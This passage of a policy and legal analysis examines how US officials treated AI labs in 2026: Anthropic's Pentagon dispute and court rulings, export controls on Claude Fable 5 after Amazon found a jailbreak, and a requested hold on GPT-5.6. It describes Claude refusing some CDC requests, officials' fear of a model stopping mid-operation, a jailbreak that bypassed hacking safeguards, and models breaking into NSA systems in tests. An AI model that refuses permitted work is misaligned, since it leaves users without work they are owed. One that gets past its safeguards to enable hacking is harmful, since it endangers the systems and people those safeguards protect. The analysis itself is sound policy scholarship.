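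The exclusions in these schemes would also matter more for AI. The Audit Policy does not cover violations that may have seriously endangered people, and the aviation system does not protect reports of accidents. Polluters and pilots still have plenty of smaller problems that are useful to report, but a similar exclusion for AI labs could remove protection from the findings officials most need to hear about. Of these schemes, only the cartel programme offers full immunity for conduct that the law treats as a grave crime.

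Aviation comes closest to reporting dangers that involve no violation. Many of the reports NASA receives describe only a confusing chart or a badly placed sign. The waiver gives pilots who fear punishment a reason to file, but the reports are useful whether or not anyone did wrong. NASA can conceal the source because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. But there are only a handful of frontier labs, so a technical description of a new model's abilities could be enough to identify its developer.

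## Refusing a customer: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The best-documented case of American officials punishing a frontier lab began in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute did not start with a report of a danger. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the punishment was lawful. Their rulings show how far officials can go against a lab that displeases them, and what the lab can do about it.

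### From trusted supplier to supply chain risk

Until then Anthropic had been a favoured supplier. Judge Rita Lin recounted the history, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick and fire on a target without a human decision.

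In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the undersecretary who was negotiating for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI can do with data about Americans. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

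Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

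Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving some agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth then ordered that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

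The formal paperwork came on March 3, under two laws that define a supply chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
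| Which court reviews it | A federal district court, here in California | The federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Result so far | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, September 25 |

Agencies obeyed the president quickly. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic. The Treasury stopped using Claude, as did the agency that oversees housing finance, which has no obvious role in national security.

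### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon's main argument was that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces fight. It said that commanders who build an operation around a tool need to know that it will work, and that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon could phone the company to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic meant this as flexibility, but Michael took it to mean that a supplier wanted a say in live operations.

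The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argued that a supplier creates an operational risk if it can withhold, alter, or attach conditions to a critical technology, even if it does not intend sabotage. In April, acting attorney general Todd Blanche similarly said that the military needs full access to any model it builds into sensitive systems, according to MeriTalk.

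*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) notes that built-in restrictions had also stopped Claude from doing what government users asked more than once before. In 2025, for instance, Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution of general principles, which a model may weigh in ways nobody planned for. Hegseth feared that an overly constrained model could shut down during an operation and cause the operation to fail.

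Michael's third reason was that he no longer trusted the company. In a four-page memo dated March 2, he wrote that the risk had grown in stages, as Anthropic insisted on its terms, used the talks for publicity and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. In a conversation with another Pentagon supplier, an Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a current military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but the D.C. Circuit accepted that the episode left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would do what it needed.

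Some of the memo's claims did not hold up in the California case. The memo said that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version first. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. The two disputed limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

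The government then argued more narrowly that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future model. This concern is reasonable, because nobody can yet inspect a model and be sure what it will do. But it applies to every lab, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque model. The difference, according to the government, was that the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic.

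### What rival labs agreed to

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. xAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work earlier that month. OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. That agreement permits all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it also rules out mass surveillance of Americans and prohibits using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said it would run the models in its own cloud, with safeguards it controls. A few days later, after criticism, it added more explicit wording on surveillance.

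OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits sound alike, but OpenAI's limit on weapons follows the law and the Pentagon's own policy, and loosens if they loosen. Anthropic's limits would have stayed in place whatever Congress or the Pentagon did. A government that objects to a supplier making rules for the military can fairly accept OpenAI's limit and reject Anthropic's.

The Pentagon's fear that a model might refuse mid-operation is harder to reconcile with the OpenAI deal. Safeguards that a supplier runs in its own cloud can interrupt a military user, whereas a contract clause that the supplier cannot enforce will not. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater." If he was right, they did not threaten operations, but if he was wrong, the Pentagon accepted a form of control from OpenAI that it had called intolerable from Anthropic.

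In the same memo, Amodei said that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. That may be true, but no other lab is known to have refused the same term, so there is no way to tell from this case whether officials would have treated a lab they liked differently. The dispute is therefore strong evidence that refusing the Pentagon can seriously harm a lab, but much weaker evidence of selective enforcement.

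### Two courts and one timeline

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation on March 26. The D.C. Circuit declined on April 8 to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war.

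The central constitutional question was whether officials had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, which the First Amendment forbids. A company claiming retaliation must show that it spoke, that officials took serious action against it, and that its speech caused the action. Both courts found the first two but disagreed on the third. In Lin's court, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

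Lin found that the government had not proved this. Anthropic had kept the same two limits for two years while the Pentagon praised it and raised its clearance. Nobody in the government mentioned a supply chain risk until the disagreement reached the newspapers. The sanctions came a day after Amodei's public refusal, and the officials who announced them complained about the company's "rhetoric", "ideology" and arrogance. The memo that justified the designation cited Anthropic's conduct in the press. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic.

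She also found that the government had not behaved as if it feared sabotage. Three days before the sanctions, Hegseth was considering an order that would have treated Claude as essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, officials and Anthropic were discussing how the government could use Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.

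Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, drew the opposite conclusion from almost the same dates, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). He noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it work. After Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 urging limits on AI weapons, the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only when Anthropic rejected a term the Pentagon considered essential. Katsas concluded that the refusal, not the speech, had caused the exclusion. He also thought that rhetoric such as Hegseth's insults was seldom a sound basis for judging whether an action is lawful.

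Katsas pointed out that Anthropic's advocacy had stayed constant, and Lin that its two limits had. But in early 2026 the Pentagon began insisting on "all lawful uses" and the argument became public. These changes came within weeks of each other, so the timeline alone cannot separate their effects. Doing so would require a case where a lab refused the terms quietly, or criticised the Pentagon loudly and then signed.

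Hegseth's ultimatum on February 24 threatened nearly the whole range of sanctions if Anthropic refused the term, which gives some support to Katsas's view. But the government told Lin that it would fear secret changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights. Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have saved Anthropic, and it weakens the view that the dispute was only about a contract term. It is plausible that Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business because it refused, and that the publicity made the punishment harsher. Neither court said this, but the two rulings are consistent with it, because the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, while Lin was also reviewing the government-wide ban and the boycott.

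### When is a refusal a form of sabotage?

The courts also disagreed about what counts as a supply chain risk. Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts by hostile parties, such as planting malicious code, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly and stubbornly insisting on a contract term. She also found procedural faults. The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from its intelligence undersecretary, but the one it used came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The law also requires the secretary to consider milder measures, but the record did not show which ones Hegseth had considered.

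Section 4713 is broader. The D.C. Circuit case depended on the meaning of its phrase "otherwise manipulate". Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026) excerpts the dissent, in which Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson described the disagreement. The government and the majority took "manipulate" in its everyday sense of operating or controlling something, whatever the motive, as a driver does with a gas pedal. Henderson thought that a word at the end of a list beginning with sabotage and malicious functions must mean something similarly underhand. On her reading, the law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether the exclusion was retaliation.

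The majority's reading matters to labs that have never argued with the Pentagon, because every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests. If building in a refusal counts as manipulating a product to deny its use, the safeguards that stop a model from helping with biological weapons could fit the definition too. No agency is likely to object to those safeguards, and an agency would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough. But if most suppliers could meet the definition, who gets excluded depends mainly on officials' judgement.

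Critics of the ruling have made similar objections. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, objects that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors less certain of their position. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when the record of congressional debates points to a narrower set of threats.

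The judges also disagreed about procedure. Katsas found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to respond. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the sanctions, since the government had shown no emergency. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which required the Pentagon to notify Hesai, a sensor maker, before labelling it a Chinese military company.

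On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, with the same three judges or the full court. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without any sign of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal Lin's ruling, so that ruling may not be final either.

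### Declining to buy, and going further

Both courts agree that the Pentagon does not have to buy Claude. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and her ruling lets it end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Katsas held that the First Amendment did not oblige the Pentagon to continue a relationship that it thought dangerous. Anthropic never claimed otherwise and had offered to help with the handover. The dispute was over the actions that went beyond ending the relationship.

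| Measure | Whom it affects | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon stops buying from Anthropic | Anthropic's direct military sales | Both courts allow it |
| Exclusion under section 4713 | The Pentagon, and contractors using Claude in work for it | In force; rehearing petition undecided at last report |
| Designation under section 3252 | Suppliers of national security systems | Lin found it unlawful |
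| Ban across federal agencies | All civilian and military agencies | Lin found it unlawful; not before the D.C. Circuit |
| Boycott by military contractors | Any company that sells to the Pentagon, even in unrelated business | Lin found it unlawful; the government conceded it had no legal basis |
| Forced supply under the Defense Production Act | Anthropic | Threatened, not used |

The second row is the hard one because, if the Pentagon merely stopped buying Claude, its contractors could still build Claude into the products they sell it. A government that honestly distrusts a component has good reason to keep it out of those products too. Lin answered that Michael's memo never gave this reason, and that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors.

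The difference between the rows is very large for a lab deciding whether to refuse. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic estimated that the full set of sanctions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much. A lab can plan for the loss of one customer much more easily than for an official who can frighten away the others.

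### What the punishment cost

Anthropic's evidence of harm to its business comes mostly from its own executives, though the government did not dispute the harm that had already occurred. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns. Defence contractors began to review their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration.

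The estimate of billions is an untested forecast, because Lin suspended most of the sanctions 27 days after they began. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. Her reasoning is fair, but it also means nobody knows what the sanctions would have done if they had lasted. As MeriTalk reported, the two courts' first rulings, on March 26 and April 8, left Anthropic free to sell to civilian agencies and let defence contractors keep using Claude in work for other customers.

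Anthropic was also unusually well placed to resist because it could pay for two lawsuits at once and agencies wanted its newest model. A smaller lab threatened with the same sanctions might have signed by the deadline, and the public might never have heard about the threat.

### Has anyone fallen silent?

Lin found that the sanctions had chilled speech and cited two briefs from outsiders. In one, trade associations for government contractors wrote that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. In the other, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the sanctions would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology's dangers.

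This evidence is weaker than it may sound. The legal test was whether the government's action would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and the government did not contest that it would. Anthropic did not have to show that anyone had stopped speaking. The briefs came from groups that wanted Anthropic to win. They describe people's fears, and Lin's account of them does not identify anyone who withheld a report or softened a warning.

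Many people did speak up. Former judges, retired officers, Catholic theologians and investors backed Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. So did the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which also joined the former's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in the California case. Microsoft, a large Pentagon supplier, supported Anthropic in California too. Anthropic also kept criticising the government, as the government's lawyers pointed out. But a company too frightened to speak would not have filed a brief, so the number of briefs doesn't show how many companies stayed silent out of fear. Employees of OpenAI and Google signed a brief in the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacities, while neither company signed one. That may be a sign of fear, but the two companies also compete with Anthropic and may simply have been content to see it excluded.

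The fears are also about public argument and contract terms, and only indirectly about reporting dangerous capabilities. The export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June are a closer test of that. Still, a cautious lawyer would notice two ways in which the dispute is relevant to disclosure.

First, Anthropic refused partly because Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons. Amodei told the Pentagon this candidly and described how the model fails. The D.C. Circuit drew largely on Anthropic's own accounts of how it trains Claude to describe the model's restrictions, and introduced the central fact with the words "As Anthropic admits". A lab that had published less about its safety training would have given the court less to quote.

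Second, Michael, who wrote the memo that treated Anthropic's public statements as a reason for distrust, is also to build the government's early-warning system for breaches and jailbreaks. Even if he runs it scrupulously, a lab on poor terms with the Pentagon will remember the memo when it considers sending him a warning.

### Why a punished lab can sue and a passed-over rival cannot

Anthropic could challenge its treatment because the government had acted against it. If officials had instead ignored a serious danger at a rival, Anthropic would have had almost no case.

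The main precedent on an agency's refusal to enforce the law is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the states, arguing that the agency had never approved the drugs for that use. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such a decision. The Court reasoned that an agency with limited staff must choose which cases to pursue, and that judges are poorly placed to second-guess its choices. An agency that does nothing also uses no force against anyone, so a court has no government action to examine. The presumption does not hold if a statute tells the agency when it must act, and the Court did not decide whether it protects an agency that abandons its duties altogether. US federal law sets few such duties for frontier models, so these exceptions offer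 little help to anyone challenging a failure to enforce.

A rival may lack standing to sue at all. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court repeated its long-standing view that one party ordinarily has no legally recognised interest in whether the government prosecutes another.

If officials instead pursue one lab for something they overlook in others, that lab can claim selective prosecution. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), it must show that officials spared others in a similar position and that they chose it for a forbidden reason, such as race, religion or the exercise of a constitutional right. It needs some evidence of both before a court will order the government to open its files. The defendants in *Armstrong* were black men charged with crack cocaine offences in Los Angeles. They showed that all 24 such cases that the local federal defender's office closed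 in 1991 had black defendants. The Court said this was not enough, because they had not identified any white suspects whom prosecutors could have charged but did not.

Such claims do occasionally succeed. The Chinese launderers in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886) won after showing that San Francisco had refused about 200 of them permission to work in wooden buildings and granted it to about 80 launderers who were not Chinese. An AI lab would struggle to find even one matching case, because there are perhaps six American frontier labs, their incidents differ, and much of the information about dangers and official responses is secret.

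Retaliation is easier to prove, since the company can rely on what officials said about it and doesn't need to find a comparable rival. Anthropic won in California this way. But in *Hartman v. Moore* (2006) and *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), the Supreme Court held that people who claim officials prosecuted or arrested them for their speech must usually show that there was no probable cause, meaning no reasonable ground to suspect a crime. A lab that has broken the law will therefore usually lose such a claim, even if officials had a bad motive. Dangerous capabilities are seldom illegal, so this rule should matter less to a lab that reports them. Such a lab will have more trouble proving causation. If it publishes a test result and officials restrict the model, they can say they acted because of the danger and not the publication, and this will often be true.

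A company can still use the government's leniency towards a rival as evidence in court. Anthropic could cite the terms the Pentagon gave OpenAI to argue that the stated reasons for its own exclusion were a pretext. It could win relief for itself this way, but no court would order the Pentagon to treat OpenAI more harshly.

This imbalance affects whether each lab reports. The disfavoured lab in the earlier example stayed silent because reporting carried a political penalty of 25 and it could bear only 10. Ignoring legal fees and delay, it would report if it believed a court was at least 60% likely to cancel the penalty, but two courts have just given opposite answers on closely related facts. The favoured lab stayed silent because it expected leniency if caught, and a competitor's lawsuit is unlikely to change that.

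## What followed when dangers were reported to the US government in 2026

Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon began with a contract term, so it is only indirect evidence of what happens to a lab that reports a danger. Four other episodes in 2026 are more direct evidence. Anthropic announced that a new model was unusually good at hacking. Amazon told officials about a jailbreak in a later Anthropic model. Officials asked OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 model. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. Officials' responses ranged from public thanks to an order that took Anthropic's best products off the market.

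### Mythos Preview: a danger that officials could use

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it only to organisations that could use its hacking skill to fix flaws. According to CPO Magazine, these included most of the largest technology companies, along with security firms and banks.

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk about a month earlier. Yet by April 19 the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The military was broadening its use of Anthropic's tools while its lawyers argued in court that those tools were a threat. Late that month, Anthropic and OpenAI briefed House Homeland Security Committee staff on their new hacking-capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*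 (2026). There is no public sign that any agency tried to restrict Mythos Preview in those weeks.

In the reporting condition, the cost of reporting, r, was probably negative in this case. Announcing that a model can break into almost any system is a warning, but it also makes the model attractive to an agency whose work includes breaking into systems. Anthropic gained an important user inside the department that had blacklisted it. Labs that report other dangers may not benefit in this way, since a model's ability to help someone make nerve gas would not attract such a customer.

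Some of the negative consequences may have come later. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, citing The Economist, reports that government specialists tested Mythos through Project Glasswing from April onwards and that the results caused serious concern. According to its headline, the next version, Mythos 5, penetrated NSA systems in controlled tests. The account is second-hand and relies partly on unofficial sources, but if it is right, officials were already nervous about this family of models when the next problem arose.

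Policy was also unsettled. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes the month before the export controls as a "blur of zigs and zags", during which Trump delayed an executive order on AI. On June 2 he signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary early access and a classified test of hacking ability. Anthropic's next release came a week later.

### Fable 5: three days on the market

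On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone and had safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a limited group. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said publicly at launch that narrow jailbreaks work on every model in the industry, and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

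Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud business, but it also develops competing models. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who took concerns to senior officials that week, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). An Amazon spokesperson, however, said that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks. It is unclear who approached whom, or whether Amazon told Anthropic first.

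A White House official told Politico that officials consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof" (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). They urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and fix the problem with the government's help. Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to withdrawing the model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

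At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, from using its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Its other models stayed available.

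The Commerce Department issued the order as an "is informed" letter, which requires a company to get a licence for certain exports. Such letters are confidential and normally concern particular customers who may be involved with weapons of mass destruction. The law forum Just Security calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

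### Two accounts of the same Friday

Anthropic gave its account that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The government's letter contained no details of the security concern. Officials had told Anthropic by phone about a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, known flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no lab could release a new model if the government applied this standard to everyone.

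Administration officials attributed the export controls to Anthropic's behaviour as much as to the flaw. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Another said the company had not taken the request seriously enough, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Several sources said officials had made it clear beforehand that Fable would be the first test case for the new executive order. Officials also thought the jailbreak was serious. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos.

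The two sides disagree about the phone calls. The official told FOX Business that Anthropic had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to the company denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said the first call included no technical details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

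The important disagreement is technical, and a test could settle it. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 suggests that the demonstration was harmless, but a technique that gets Fable to find an easy flaw might also get it to find a hard one. Officials claim that it could, but their evidence is anonymous statements and an unpublished report. A fair test would use Amazon's technique on Fable against targets that Mythos 5 can break into and GPT-5.5 cannot. If Fable failed, Anthropic was right that the flaw was narrow. If it succeeded, officials had good reason to want the model offline quickly, whatever they thought of the company.

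A jailbreak in Fable also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected users. Officials may have worried about the underlying model reaching foreigners at all. That concern fits the reported alarm over the government's own tests, but less well the ban on Anthropic's Canadian and British researchers. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation told Reuters that the order "was not well thought-out".

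### What it cost, and how it ended

The controls lasted 18 days. The lost sales are unknown, but the timing was bad for Anthropic, which had recently filed for a stock market listing after investors valued it at $965 billion. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that the risk of officials switching off its models again would weigh on that listing.

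Many of the complaints came from customers. More than a hundred executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the ban. They wrote that it took the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", in a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in Axios's *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research. If he is right, labs will have a reason to make their models worse at finding flaws, or at least to advertise the skill less.

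In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called its willingness to remove America's best models from foreign use arbitrary and abrupt. The ban also hurt labs that had done nothing, because a foreign bank that saw Fable become unavailable overnight has as much reason to worry about depending on OpenAI as on Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) quotes the expert Chorzempa warning that export controls always encourage alternative suppliers.

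Officials relented in stages. In late June they let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. They lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned to all users, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its other partners. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, though only for approved American organisations. This suggests that officials cared a good deal about who was using the model, as well as its jailbreak.

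Anthropic added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in most cases and passes the user to a weaker model. It admitted that the filter would also block more harmless requests. It promised to expand the government's early access to models that could affect national security, share information about jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and devote research teams to this work. It also agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to develop a common scale for jailbreak severity. In return, it asked for regulation "applied equally across frontier model developers".

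After another company's report led to the order, Anthropic promised to report more itself. A hostile government can increase disclosure this way, at least on paper. But Anthropic had already let the government test Fable before launch, so some of the promises extended existing practice, and the information goes to officials, not the public.

The episode shows that a partner can report a lab's weakness within days, and that officials will act quickly if the lab then resists them. It does not show that officials punish labs for reporting their own dangers, because Amazon reported the jailbreak and Anthropic may not have known about it beforehand. Anthropic's general warning about jailbreaks at launch did not protect it, but there is no sign that officials used the warning against it.

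Since outsiders are likely to find its flaws, a lab could look harder for them itself and tell the government first, which would also let it describe them in its own terms. It could instead restrict outside testing. FOX Business describes Amazon and the five other companies as testing the release, and a lab that regards its testers as potential informants may want fewer of them, or a contract that stops them from disclosing what they find.

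### GPT-5.6: a request before release

On June 25, with Fable still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

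The stated reason for the request was security, and it is not clear that anyone had reported a particular danger. No legal order backed the request, but OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department shut down a rival's product, so it had reason to take the request seriously.

After negotiating, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July. In August it began offering the model to federal customers through a service the government had already cleared, according to Defense One (2026). The public release came at most about five weeks after the reported request. How much of that time was delay is unknown without OpenAI's original planned release date.

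OpenAI's Sam Altman was publicly content. "This was our first time through it," he told CNBC, and he expected to improve the process next time. Axios reported that he also said a lab needs to be confident in its safety claims "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast". That is sound advice after Fable, but a lab could follow it by testing more thoroughly or by claiming less.

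Officials also described the two cases differently. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, whereas the White House denied having ruled on GPT-5.6. This may be only because Commerce had a formal order to lift for Fable but not for GPT-5.6.

In August, OpenAI volunteered a more alarming finding, that its next model, Astra, posed potentially critical hacking risks, and it introduced new safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On September 1 it confirmed that Astra had reached its "critical" threshold. It still planned a broad release, but would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported. This is closer to true self-reporting than anything in the Fable case, and there is no public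 sign of a penalty. However, OpenAI had announced its own restriction along with the danger, which left officials less to demand.

### Cryptography: two labs with similar news

Anthropic published some code-breaking research freely. On July 28, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

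Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. The labs said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public, and that newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, did not share the weaknesses.

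Both labs had told the government privately. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that talks had been going on since the summer, and that Google took part to a lesser extent. The labs told the NSA and CAISI that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work, and the administration asked the labs to stop.

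It is not entirely clear which companies paused. The Reuters report *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) states that all three did, Anthropic from October and Google in November. VandeHei is less certain that all of them complied. The joint statement describes restricted access to the findings, tighter security and new safeguards, but does not mention a pause.

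The public learned of the findings on December 2, when the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in use but did not "present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA also urged the owners of classified systems to replace their encryption faster. In its release, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA credited the labs with working with the government to "responsibly disclose" what they had found. The White House circulated the labs' statement. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the administration's AI task force, praised the cooperation of the labs, including Anthropic, which Trump had called a radical left company nine months earlier.

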